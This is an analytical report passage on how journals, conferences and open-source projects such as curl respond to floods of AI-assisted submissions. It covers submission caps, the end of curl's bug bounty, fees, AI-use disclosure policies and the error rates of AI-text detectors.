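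There is little evidence of what these caps achieve. ICLR introduced a limit of 20 papers per author for its 2027 conference, but fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded 20 the year before, so the limit can have directly removed only a small part of the load. The organisers chose 20 to stop extreme cases without putting junior researchers at risk at short notice, and they do not regard it as a reasonable number of papers. Many of the authors who had exceeded 20 had acceptance rates well below the conference average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted, which suggests that a lower cap would mostly have excluded weak papers from this group. ICLR plans to publish data on the outcome.

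A cap at one venue may also shift reviewing work to others. The political science editors hope that productive authors will send their other manuscripts to more suitable journals. This is sensible if the authors had been aiming too high, but those journals still have to find reviewers. The total work falls only if authors write fewer papers or drop their weakest ones, and no single journal can observe whether they do.

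When a funder has a fixed budget, a cap that applies to everyone hurts the average applicant less than it seems to. At a one-in-five success rate, an applicant has about an 89% chance of at least one grant from ten applications and a 74% chance from six. But if everyone sends fewer, fewer applications compete for the same number of grants, so each has a better chance. Applicants also spend less time writing. arXiv has no fixed number of places, so an author who reaches its cap waits until the next month.

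### Whose quota does a joint paper use?

Most research papers have several authors, so a venue has to decide which authors' limits a paper counts toward. arXiv counts it only toward the submitter's. This protects junior researchers, who can submit a joint paper themselves when a senior colleague has reached the limit, but it is also easy to get around. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Avasthi (2026), an open science advocate who opposes the cap, points out that a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can rotate its submitters in the same way.

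Counting a paper against every co-author's cap closes that route but penalizes people for their colleagues' output. If the cap is one paper and a professor has submitted one with each of two students, one of the papers must be rejected, and a student who submitted only that paper loses it. Cao and colleagues prove that with two authors it is always possible to reject papers so that each author loses only their excess, but with three or more it sometimes isn't.

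Conferences that cap submissions per author can avoid some of the harm to co-authors. Several of them reject whatever an author registers after reaching the limit. Suppose a professor registers 11 papers under a cap of ten, and the last is co-written with a student who has no other submission. The conference rejects that paper. The professor would lose one paper either way, but rejecting one she wrote alone would have spared the student. Cao and colleagues propose that conferences choose which papers to reject based on the share of each author's submissions that would be lost. A conference could also let the professor choose, though the student might not trust her to keep his paper.

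Shah suggests charging less for papers with more authors. The obvious version divides the charge equally, so that each author of a five-person paper uses a fifth of a slot. This makes it profitable to add people who did no work. Shah instead bases the charge on the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to the number of authors:

charge to each author = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/number of authors).

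Here N₁ is the number of papers the venue allows someone who always writes alone, and N∞ is the ceiling for any author, however many co-authors they have. Each author begins with a budget of N₁. With N₁ set at 2 and N∞ at 20, a five-author paper uses 0.49 of each author's budget. The table shows how many whole papers an author could submit if every paper had the same number of authors.

| Authors on each paper | Every paper counts as one | Charge divided equally | Shah's rule |
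|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 5 |

The calculation uses a model of how much credit readers give each author. Earlier researchers had checked the model against surveys, and it gives the first author of a five-person paper about 44% of the credit. Under equal division, a solo author who added four invented colleagues to each paper could submit ten papers and get more than twice the credit she would get without them. Under Shah's rule, she could submit four and would get slightly less credit than without them.

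This protection depends on people discounting credit as the model assumes. A university that counts papers but ignores the number of names on each would still reward padding. Shah's rule also can't distinguish a real team from a padded list of names, so it only makes padding less attractive.

### The same rule for everyone

A forum with a uniform cap doesn't have to determine who used AI, so it needs no detector and accuses nobody of cheating. Authors can check in advance whether they may submit. A second-language writer who used a model to correct her grammar gets the same two slots as a native speaker who wrote unaided. Authors who stay within the cap may also benefit, if Dietterich is right that a few people's papers have been delaying everyone else's.

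Avasthi objects that if a small share of authors causes the strain, arXiv should restrict those authors. arXiv still reserves the right to ask a particular author to submit less, but somebody has to examine each case and defend the decision, and arXiv introduced the cap because its moderators were already short of time. A targeted rule would be fairer to productive researchers if arXiv could apply it accurately and with little work. JPART's separate count of papers rejected without review is one way to do this.

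A cap that is the same for everyone burdens some people more than others. Avasthi lists the people she expects the limit to affect, including a lab with three papers ready after two years of work and a student posting thesis chapters. The lab can have three people submit, but the student, if she is the sole author, has to spread her chapters over several months and loses a slot if a moderator wrongly rejects one. So the cap mainly constrains people who work alone, whether or not they are honest.

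Another disagreement is about whether slower publication is a loss. Cutts compares the cap to a pen-pal app whose deliberate delays made her think harder about what she wrote, and she argues that publishing more papers is not the same as making scientific progress. Avasthi thinks that preprint servers exist to share small and unfinished results, such as a failed experiment that could save another lab months, and that a cap encourages authors to hold these back. Both effects are plausible. If authors respond by combining three thin papers into one, arXiv's moderators probably save time because they check each paper only briefly, but peer reviewers save much less because they have to check the same experiments either way.

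Some caps are deliberately stricter for some people than for others. ICLR 2027 allows each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference, which mainly affects people who have never published at a major AI conference. About 20% of the previous year's submissions had no author among the reviewers. Editors rejected a quarter of these papers without review, and the conference accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But the organisers said many of these papers were excellent. About 40% of the 20%, or 8% of all submissions, came from authors who had submitted more than one such paper, so the limit could have stopped only some of that 8%.

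Authors can avoid this limit by adding a qualified co-author, and ICLR acknowledges that this gives established researchers a reason to lend their names to work they did not do. A student with a well-known supervisor already has such a co-author, but a self-taught researcher with two good papers and no contacts has to choose which one to submit.

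## Removing rewards, charging fees and closing the intake

A quota limits how much each person may send but doesn't change their reasons for sending it. A forum can change those reasons by removing what senders hope to gain or by charging them up front. If that fails, it can stop accepting submissions for a while. The data-transfer tool curl has stopped paying for security reports and has closed its intake for a month, but it has rejected charging a fee. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures over time, so outsiders can see what happened after each change. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he puts the number of curl installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else, so a serious flaw could do a lot of damage.

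### Nearly seven years of bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a real security flaw. curl launched one in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes. As Brockmeier reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), the rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By January 2026 the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities.

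Most reports were wrong even in the early years. Of the 415 that curl had received by the start of 2024, 64 described vulnerabilities, 77 mostly described ordinary bugs, and the other 274 did neither. The confirmed rate, the share of reports that prove to be what they claim, was about 15%. The team could tolerate this because it usually recognised bad reports quickly. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%. By that July, Stenberg counted about a fifth of submissions as AI slop, and the others had become worse too. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who sent those, though less visibly.

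Bad reports had also become slower to dismiss. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours apiece. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. If 15% of reports were confirmed, the team would spend 10 to 80 person-hours for every real vulnerability, and at 5% it would spend 30 to 240. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it. One report from May 2025 included a demonstration program and a debugger log for an attack on HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the log was fake.

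The team first tried to change how people reported. It added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. That worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Disclosure rules in other forums have the same weakness. The team also banned people who sent slop, but they could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, which matters to an experienced researcher but not to someone who joined last week. Publicly ridiculing people who sent slop reports had some effect but did not end them.

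Meanwhile, the bounty gave people a reason to keep trying:

average gain from a report = chance of confirmation × reward − value of the time it takes.

A 5% chance of a $500 reward is worth $25, which is too little for a day spent constructing a plausible flaw but good money for five minutes with a chatbot, even if the curl team then spends half a day on the report. Stenberg thought the $10,000 prize explained why people labelled every report critical. He also thought many senders believed they were helping, and warned that removing the money might not stop them.

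The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg expected the best researchers to keep reporting, though he had earlier conceded that some skilled professionals would lose interest. Reporting still carried some reward, since finding a flaw in such a well-known program can help a security researcher's career.

### More reports, and better ones

On the same day, curl stopped recommending HackerOne and sent reporters to GitHub's private form, partly to make the change obvious. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Later that month he found that the inflow had "dried out substantially", but he did not know whether ending the bounty or moving to GitHub had caused the drop.

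GitHub's form worked poorly for the team. It emailed the full text of each report, which could leak an undisclosed vulnerability. The team also could not publish the reports it rejected, or label the slop to count it. On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without offering rewards.

The volume of reports rose again. By April the project was getting reports at about double the 2025 rate, and Stenberg put the confirmed rate at 15% to 16%. By late May it was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and almost all of them showed signs of AI. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that made-up reports had practically vanished since the spring. He declines to call the new ones slop because they are usually accurate, though far too long.

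A valid report makes more work than a false one. The team has to verify the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out which versions contain it and publish an advisory, while corresponding with the reporter. At 3.5 reports a week and a confirmed rate of 5%, roughly the situation in 2025, a team confirms one vulnerability about every six weeks. At seven reports a week and 15%, it confirms about one every week. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. He wrote in the June release notes that the team had added fewer new features than it wanted because of this work.

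Some people who object to AI told him to ignore anything a model had helped write. He replied that a real flaw endangers users no matter how someone found it. He and several colleagues also sell support contracts that require them to deliver secure releases.

### Money, platform and better AI

Reports got better after the bounty ended, but the cause is unclear because the platform changed on the same day and AI tools were improving throughout. The table lists the changes alongside the results.

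| Period | Cash rewards | Where reports went | Reports received | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | Yes | HackerOne | Under two a week | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Two to four a week | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer than before | No figure |
| March–June 2026 | No | HackerOne | About seven a week, then more | 15–16% in April |
| July 2026 | No | Closed | One stray email | None |
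| 3–8 August 2026 | No | HackerOne | Seven | One so far |
| Mid-October 2026 | No | HackerOne | About ten a day | No figure |

The bounty cannot fully explain the flood of 2025. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply. At the talk that Brockmeier describes, somebody from a project that had never offered a bounty said that its reports had increased by 600%. Money may still have made curl's flood worse, perhaps because curl is so well known.

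The fall in February is equally hard to interpret. Would-be reporters had lost the reward and had to submit reports somewhere new, but they could also read about curl's decision in the press, because journalists had noticed the planned change in mid-January. Reports rose again after curl returned to HackerOne. The move to GitHub may have put people off, but the arrival of better tools could also explain the rise.

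Better AI is the most likely source of the sound reports. Reports also improved at the Linux kernel and many other projects, and at the kernel the improvement began before curl ended its bounty. Better models may also have reduced the number of fabricated reports, since a careless person with a good tool is less likely to report a bug in a function that doesn't exist. But ending the bounty may have driven careless people away, and curl's figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

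Publicity added to the confusion. In May Stenberg wrote that Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, had found just one vulnerability in curl. AISLE (2026), a company that looks for security flaws with AI, claims that his post set off a surge in research and, as a result, in reports. AISLE was advertising its own results, but the claim is plausible because a famous program with apparently few flaws left is an attractive target.

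A higher confirmed rate also doesn't mean that fewer useless reports arrived. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that about 43% of reports for most of 2026 described "just a bug". Another 15% were vulnerabilities, so about 42% were neither, or about three of the seven reports that arrived each week. Towards the end of 2025, only three or four reports arrived each week, so there cannot have been many more than three useless ones. These are rough averages from different months, but they suggest that the number of useless reports may have barely changed, even though their share fell sharply.

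The sequence does show that ending cash rewards is not enough to keep volume down, and that a project can receive plenty of sound reports without paying for them. A fairer test of the bounty's effect would use the projects in HackerOne's comparison. If confirmed rates also tripled in 2026 at the projects that kept paying, ending the bounty probably contributed little to curl's recovery.

Curl may also get free reports more easily than most projects do. AISLE's engineers have found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year, and the company advertises in a post that it has found more than twice as many as its nearest rival. A firm can recover its expenses through such publicity, but it has much less to gain from a small library that few customers have heard of. An independent researcher who relied on rewards for income may have stopped looking at curl.

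### Deposits and entry fees

Many people have suggested that curl charge for each report and return the money if the report is good. Such a deposit weeds out senders who know that their reports are probably worthless. Leaving aside the sender's time,

average gain = chance of confirmation × reward − chance of rejection × deposit.

Under curl's old bounty, someone with a 5% chance of winning $500 would still gain $15.50 on average after putting down a $10 deposit. The deposit would have to exceed $26 before they lost money on average. For someone with a 1% chance, a little over $5 would be enough. If a project offers no reward, even a small deposit makes worthless reports unprofitable, although people who want fame, or who sincerely believe the chatbot, may pay it anyway.

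One LWN reader, commenting under Brockmeier's article, proposed charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each real bug. A reporter would break even with a 50% chance of success, but curl's confirmed rate has never been near that. If the $20 went only to confirmed vulnerabilities, at a rate of 15%, reporters would get back an average of $3 for every $10 they paid. Most of those who lost money would be honest, since even experienced researchers often disagree with the team about whether a fault counts as a vulnerability. If curl also returned the money for plain bugs, about 58% of this year's reporters would have got it back, and the charge would fall mainly on those who had found nothing.

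Stenberg has considered charging a fee at least twice. In July 2025 he accepted that a fee would slow people down significantly but called it "rather hostile" for a project trying to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had any way to collect the money. When he announced the end of the bounty, he added that international payments are complicated, and that refunds, disputed card charges and complaints would add work for a team trying to reduce it. A fee would also stop some people who had found real flaws. He preferred to drop the reward first, but acknowledged that curl might have to charge one day.

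A deposit would also turn technical disagreements into arguments about money. The team already spends time debating with reporters whether a bug is a vulnerability, and reporters who stood to lose $26 would have another reason to keep arguing. The project would keep the money whenever it rejected a report, so even a fair rejection could look self-interested. Whether people paid the deposit would also depend on what they could afford as well as how confident they were. A company that sends dozens of reports from a scanner would hardly notice $10 each, whereas a student without an international bank card could not submit any.

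Academic journals are better placed to charge for submissions than projects that receive reports of security flaws. Some economics and finance journals already do, and an author who wants a publication may have a university to pay the fee. People who report a flaw are mostly doing the project a favour, and if it asks them for money they can keep quiet or publish the flaw where attackers will see it. To find out whether fees deter weak papers or only authors who cannot afford them, a journal would have to compare its rejection rate and the range of its authors' countries and institutions before and after it began to charge.

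### A month without reports

curl's next measure was to stop reading. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the project would not accept or handle vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. It paused the HackerOne form and ignored security reports sent by email. Ordinary bug reports and pull requests stayed open, and people with paid support contracts kept their usual service. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up.

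In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg says the break worked and calls the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He reports that his colleagues felt relieved within days. They reviewed waiting pull requests, improved the documentation and took holidays. Only one report reached his private address, and he ignored it.

Everyone expected a rush of reports on 3 August. At one report a day, the closure would have held back about 33. The first arrived within 30 minutes, but according to *Daniel's week*, Stenberg's newsletter, for August 2026, the team had received only seven by the end of the week and had confirmed one, of low severity. According to the newsletter for 11 April, a week in April had brought the same numbers. The second week of August was also quiet.

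Nobody knows what happened to the missing reports. Researchers may have moved on to other projects, found that the June release had already fixed their flaws, or taken holidays themselves. Reports to other security teams on which Stenberg serves had not really slowed, so a general summer lull does not fully explain the change. Some people may also have kept their findings to themselves and lost interest, in which case those flaws stayed in the code.

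By early September there was an "extensive queue" of reports, most of them from AISLE, according to the newsletter for 5 September. The team had again stopped assessing reports for a few days to prepare a release properly. By mid-October about ten new reports were arriving each day. Closing for a month gave the people reading reports a rest, but it did not reduce arrivals for long.

Closing the intake may delay the response to a serious flaw. When asked what would happen in an emergency, Stenberg had said, "Then we get to read about it in August", unless the person asking bought a support contract. curl assigns its own entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and anyone who does so must respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg closed the intake anyway, reasoning that another body could assign an entry if necessary, which it never was.

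A flaw found later shows the risk of closing the intake. A researcher at Anthropic reported it on 15 September, and Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, describes it as one of curl's worst in a long time. It let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, though Stenberg considers the necessary conditions extremely difficult to meet. The flaw affected versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, according to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026), so it was already in people's software during the July closure. The team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks, shipping the fix 29 days after the report. If the report had been ready on 1 July, nobody would have read it for 33 days, and users would have waited about twice as long for the fix.

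The lack of known serious harm in July is weak evidence that closing the intake was safe. Only two other curl flaws have been published as high severity since 2021, so most months would pass without one. An attacker who found a flaw in July would also have had good reason to keep it secret. Stenberg wrote in August that he did not yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage, though he would be surprised if they had.

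During a closure, paying customers are the only people who can still get the team's attention. The project also told them, along with the maintainers of Linux distributions, about the September flaw before it told the public, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). Everyone else benefits from their payments, which allow some maintainers to work on curl full time. But somebody who depends on curl inside a phone or a car can hardly buy a support contract for it, and a researcher who finds a flaw has no reason to. A project that sells priority access could also be tempted to neglect the free channel. The closure did not bring curl any new customers, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users were not worried. They could equally have failed to notice the closure, or been unable to get a contract approved in five weeks.

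### Asking the public to help

The October surge came close to overwhelming the team. The newsletter for 24 October describes a week spent mostly on sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing reports. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Over 90% of reports in recent years have been below high severity, so most of the work now happens in public.

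*Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains the procedure. A maintainer labels each new security report for assessment, and anyone may comment on it. The team then decides whether the fault is a vulnerability and how severe it is, and reconsiders if somebody makes a convincing objection. It merges a fix as soon as one works. The formal advisory follows with the next release, perhaps several weeks later.

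Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that handling minor flaws publicly does not reduce the work each report takes, but he hopes more people will share it. Until now, whenever curl announced a fix, many researchers with AI tools searched it for mistakes and omissions, and he would like them to do so before the release. However, attackers can also read the tracker, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before most people have patched it. He accepts this risk for minor flaws because he sees no way to avoid it.

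The team considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but a reporter can appeal under the CVE programme's rules, and if curl refuses an entry for a real vulnerability, someone else will issue one. Instead, the team has raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Many recent reports describe misbehaviour that a model found in combinations of options hardly anyone would use, and curl increasingly treats these as ordinary bugs. Its disclosure policy also asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations.

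The new process had its first large test after a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding security flaws in important open-source code. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg posted the 45 claims to the tracker over several days to spare his colleagues. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three were not bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining claim would have created the flaw it was supposed to remove.

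The confirmed rate was therefore 11%, below curl's average for the year, though the stricter standard explains some of the difference. An earlier scan with Mythos marked five findings as confirmed, but after several hours' work the team agreed with only one. The November reports did much better at finding faults of any kind, with 41 of the 45 identifying a real fault in the code.

Nearly two weeks after the email, 11 of those faults were still unfixed. They were mostly theoretical problems that no user had run into, and turning the long reports into working fixes often took a person some effort. Stenberg was glad the bugs had been reported, but he wrote that if the findings stayed this trivial, curl might reconsider taking part.

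## Declaring and detecting machine-written text

curl's question about AI use soon stopped getting honest answers, but many other forums still ask it. The question is a provenance requirement, a rule that a submission must show who sent it or how it was made. To find out how a text was made, a forum can take the sender's word or test the text itself. A declaration takes seconds to read but works only if senders are honest. A test can catch dishonest senders, but it also accuses some honest ones.

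### What 281 projects ask for

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found rules on contributors' use of AI in 245, or about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281. Of 92 policies kept in their own file, eight date from 2025 and 84 from 2026, and projects had already revised about half of them.

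The researchers read each policy and recorded what it allowed. The table gives the shares for three kinds of contribution.

| Use of AI for | Permitted or encouraged | Forbidden | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and documentation | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Comments and discussion | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Bug and security reports | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

Most projects accept AI-written code, but those with a rule about AI in discussion usually want people to write their own messages. This makes sense if the aim is to save maintainers' reading time, because automatic tests can check part of a code change, while a maintainer has to read every comment. A ban on AI in discussion is hardest on people who struggle to write in English. Directus, a data-management tool, avoids this problem by letting contributors use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write.

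Permission usually comes with conditions. About two-thirds of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, which generally means the contributor has to review, understand and test the work and be able to explain it. Fewer (43.4%) hold the contributor responsible for the result. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, only 4.6% say disclosure is unnecessary, and the rest don't mention it.

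An earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that 78% allowed AI help. The later figure of 83.3% is weak evidence that projects are becoming more relaxed, because the earlier study compared policies that allowed AI with those that discouraged it, while the later one compared them only with bans. The later sample also included the 36 hand-picked organisations.

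The 281 policies contain 188 countermeasures against slop. The most common is to close pull requests with little or no review (91), followed by banning or blocking users (39) and refusing work from agents that run without supervision (26). The others are much rarer:

- restrictions on new or outside contributors (9)
- approval before a pull request (6)
- instructions addressed to AI agents (4)
- labels on suspect pull requests (4)
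- a cap on pull requests, a halt to accepting them, or public denunciation of the sender (3 each).

Closing pull requests accounts for 48% of the countermeasures, but at most a third of the policies threaten it.

When a maintainer misjudges someone, some of these countermeasures do much more harm than others. Vitest, a software testing tool, labels a submission "maybe automated" and closes it after three days unless a real person responds, so an honest sender loses only the time it takes to reply. Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list of people who send bad AI work and blocks their future contributions. Other projects may use the list too, so a mistaken entry could get someone blocked there as well.

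### What counts as a declaration

Projects disagree about where contributors should declare AI use and what they should say. Of the 105 places that the policies name, 68 are pull request descriptions and 28 are commit messages. Some projects ask for the name of the tool, and others ask how the contributor used it. RustPython, a Python interpreter, asks for a line beginning "Assisted-by" and rejects the "Co-authored-by" line that many coding agents add by default. Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove AI co-author lines. Someone who works on several projects can easily break one project's rule by following another's.

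Deciding how much AI help contributors must declare is also difficult. Many policies ask only about "significant" or "substantial" use and leave contributors to guess what that means. Under the policy of the game engine Godot, a change of fewer than 15 lines is presumed trivial. Kornia, a computer-vision library, asks contributors to choose between human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. Its policy says that the last two overlap and that nobody will be punished for choosing the wrong one.

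A declaration can help a reviewer even if it doesn't affect the decision. The reviewer learns that the sender may not fully understand the code, and the change is easier to find if someone later discovers that the model copied protected material. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, says it wants disclosure for productive reviews and does not use it to police tools. The database project ClickHouse does not require disclosure, because it regards AI as an ordinary tool like a keyboard. As more contributors use AI, reviewers will learn less from a yes-or-no declaration, and an account of what the sender checked will become more useful.

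Debian, which produces one of the main versions of Linux, voted in August 2026 to encourage contributors to disclose AI help without requiring it, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force have also debated disclosure.

### How many people declare

In the sample that Raskin and colleagues studied, maintainers had labelled 1,786 pull requests as slop, believing them to be AI-written. Only 13.9% of these disclosed AI use at the start. This figure does not measure compliance with disclosure rules, since some of the projects may not have had one and some of the senders may not have used AI. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), another study of open-source policies, notes that little is known about compliance, or about whether maintainers treat contributions differently once someone has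 disclosed AI use.

Declarations of AI use are becoming more common. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind some of the most widely used software packages. The share of commits with an explicit sign of AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Over the first half of 2026 it was 4.13%, compared with under 1% in a RedMonk analysis that covered fifteen large projects and looked for fewer kinds of sign. These figures include both deliberate declarations and lines that a coding agent added automatically. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) concludes that developers treat crediting an AI tool as strategic communication, so even deliberate declarations may depend on the reaction they expect.

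Contributors have some reason to stay silent. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers were readier to accept a person's reorganisation of code (52%) than an AI-written one (20%). Suppose these figures were the chances of acceptance, and that a project rejected anyone it caught hiding AI use. Declaring would then give the sender a better chance only if

chance of getting caught > 1 − (acceptance rate after declaring ÷ acceptance rate when reviewers believe a person did the work).

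With these figures, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 62%. A ban for concealment would lower that threshold because the sender would have more to lose. Treating declared AI work like any other work would also lower it. The Deno project, which develops a system for running JavaScript, promises no penalty for using AI, but its maintainers reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed use. This protects honest AI users, but maintainers can also reject a pull request written entirely by hand because they wrongly suspect AI use.

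Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026) analysed 385 AI policies to study what changed after projects adopted them. According to Hora and colleagues, the study linked adoption to more disclosure, more engagement by maintainers and richer discussion in review. Rahman and colleagues report that it also associated adoption with differences in code quality.

These associations do not establish that the policies caused the changes. Explicit signs of AI use rose elevenfold in a year across the widely used packages, so a project that wrote a policy in early 2026 would probably have seen more disclosure anyway. The best comparison would be with similar projects that had no policy during the same months. Richer discussion may mean that maintainers are teaching contributors who want to learn, or that they are spending longer on each submission. A project that adopted a policy to save reading time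 would need to measure that time directly.

### How detectors work

One early method uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The detector runs the text through a model and measures how well the model predicted it. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the words that appear).

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gave each word a probability of one in ten, and 50 if it gave each word one in 50. Models tend to choose words that other models also give a high probability, so the detector treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. But many people write predictably too, especially in legal notices and standard descriptions of methods, or when using a language they are still learning.

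Developers of newer commercial detectors usually collect human texts, have models write others of the same kind, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier gives each new text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which to flag it. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones. Short texts give any detector less evidence, which is a particular problem for forums where many submissions are a paragraph long.

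Both methods assess only the text, so they cannot show whether the sender checked the facts, came up with the ideas or agrees with the result. In a forum that allows AI help, even a correct flag does not prove that anyone broke a rule.

### Nine innocent people or 45

How often a detector's accusations are wrong depends on its error rate and on how much machine-written text it examines. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 items, of which models wrote 100 and people wrote 900. A detector that catches 90% of the machine-written items flags 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the human-written items, it accuses nine innocent people, who make up 9% of the 99 senders it flags. If the false positive rate is 5%, it accuses 45 innocent people, a third of the 135 it flags. In general,

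share of accusations that are wrong = human-written items flagged ÷ all items flagged.

The table repeats the calculation for forums with different amounts of machine-written text. The detector catches 90% of it in every case.

| Machine-written items in 1,000 | Innocent people accused at 1% | Share of accusations wrong | Innocent people accused at 5% | Share of accusations wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
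| 10 | 10 | 52% | 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 25 | 5% |

The same detector's flags are therefore much less reliable in a forum with few machine-written comments than in a flooded one. The two technical dockets at the US Federal Communications Commission, where a detector classed 1.4% of comments as fully AI-generated, are close to the first row. An agency that disregarded every flagged comment there could be wrong about half the time, even with a false positive rate of 1%.

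Even a detector with a low false positive rate can lead a large forum to wrongly accuse many people. If people had written half of arXiv's September 2026 submissions without AI, a false positive rate of 1% would have meant about 200 wrongful accusations. Frequent contributors face a higher risk because their work is tested repeatedly. If each of 20 submissions has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 18%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that misclassifies someone's writing once may do so again. False flags might therefore fall mostly on a few people, who would have to keep proving that they wrote their own work.

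The harm also depends on what a flag leads to. If the forum spent five minutes reviewing each of the 135 flagged items in the 5% example, the work would take about 11 hours, and the 45 innocent senders might never know they had been flagged. If the forum rejected all 135 automatically, those 45 people would lose their work.

### Accuracy and second-language writers

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair to some writers dates from the first months after ChatGPT appeared. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English-test essays from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the second-language essays, the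 false positive rate fell to about 12%.

The result fits the way perplexity works, since people with smaller vocabularies tend to use more common words. But the sample was small and came from one source, and later tests suggest that the bias was specific to those detectors. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study. The detectors were almost always right, and the researchers found no bias against non-native speakers. However, the training essays closely resembled the essays used to test the detectors, an advantage a detector would not have with an unfamiliar kind of document.

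Commercial detectors have also improved. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them with an open-source detector on texts of many kinds and lengths. Pangram, the detector behind the estimates for ICLR and *Organization Science*, had error rates close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much AI text. This agrees with the company's own test on older reviews.

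These results are good evidence that the best detectors rarely mistake unaided human writing for a model's. They are weaker evidence about text from models released since the tests, which may be harder to recognise. Sem-Detect, for example, missed far more generated reviews when they came from models outside its training data. Text that mixes human and machine writing is also harder to classify than the unmixed examples in most tests, as the disagreement between Pangram and Sem-Detect over polished reviews showed.

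Even a detector that made no mistakes could burden second-language writers more than others, because they have more reason to ask a model to correct their prose. A forum that wants to treat them fairly has to decide whether it objects to AI polishing at all.

### Two rules for reviewers at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to detect some AI use without judging anyone's writing style. Its 2026 conference had two policies for reviewers because some researchers saw AI as a way to improve peer review and others saw it as a danger to academia (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Policy A prohibited LLMs at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish the review. One aim was to respect authors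 who did not want anyone to put their papers into an LLM (ICML, *LLM Policy*).

Reviewers stated which policy they preferred. The organisers assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or said either was acceptable, and these reviewers explicitly agreed to follow it.

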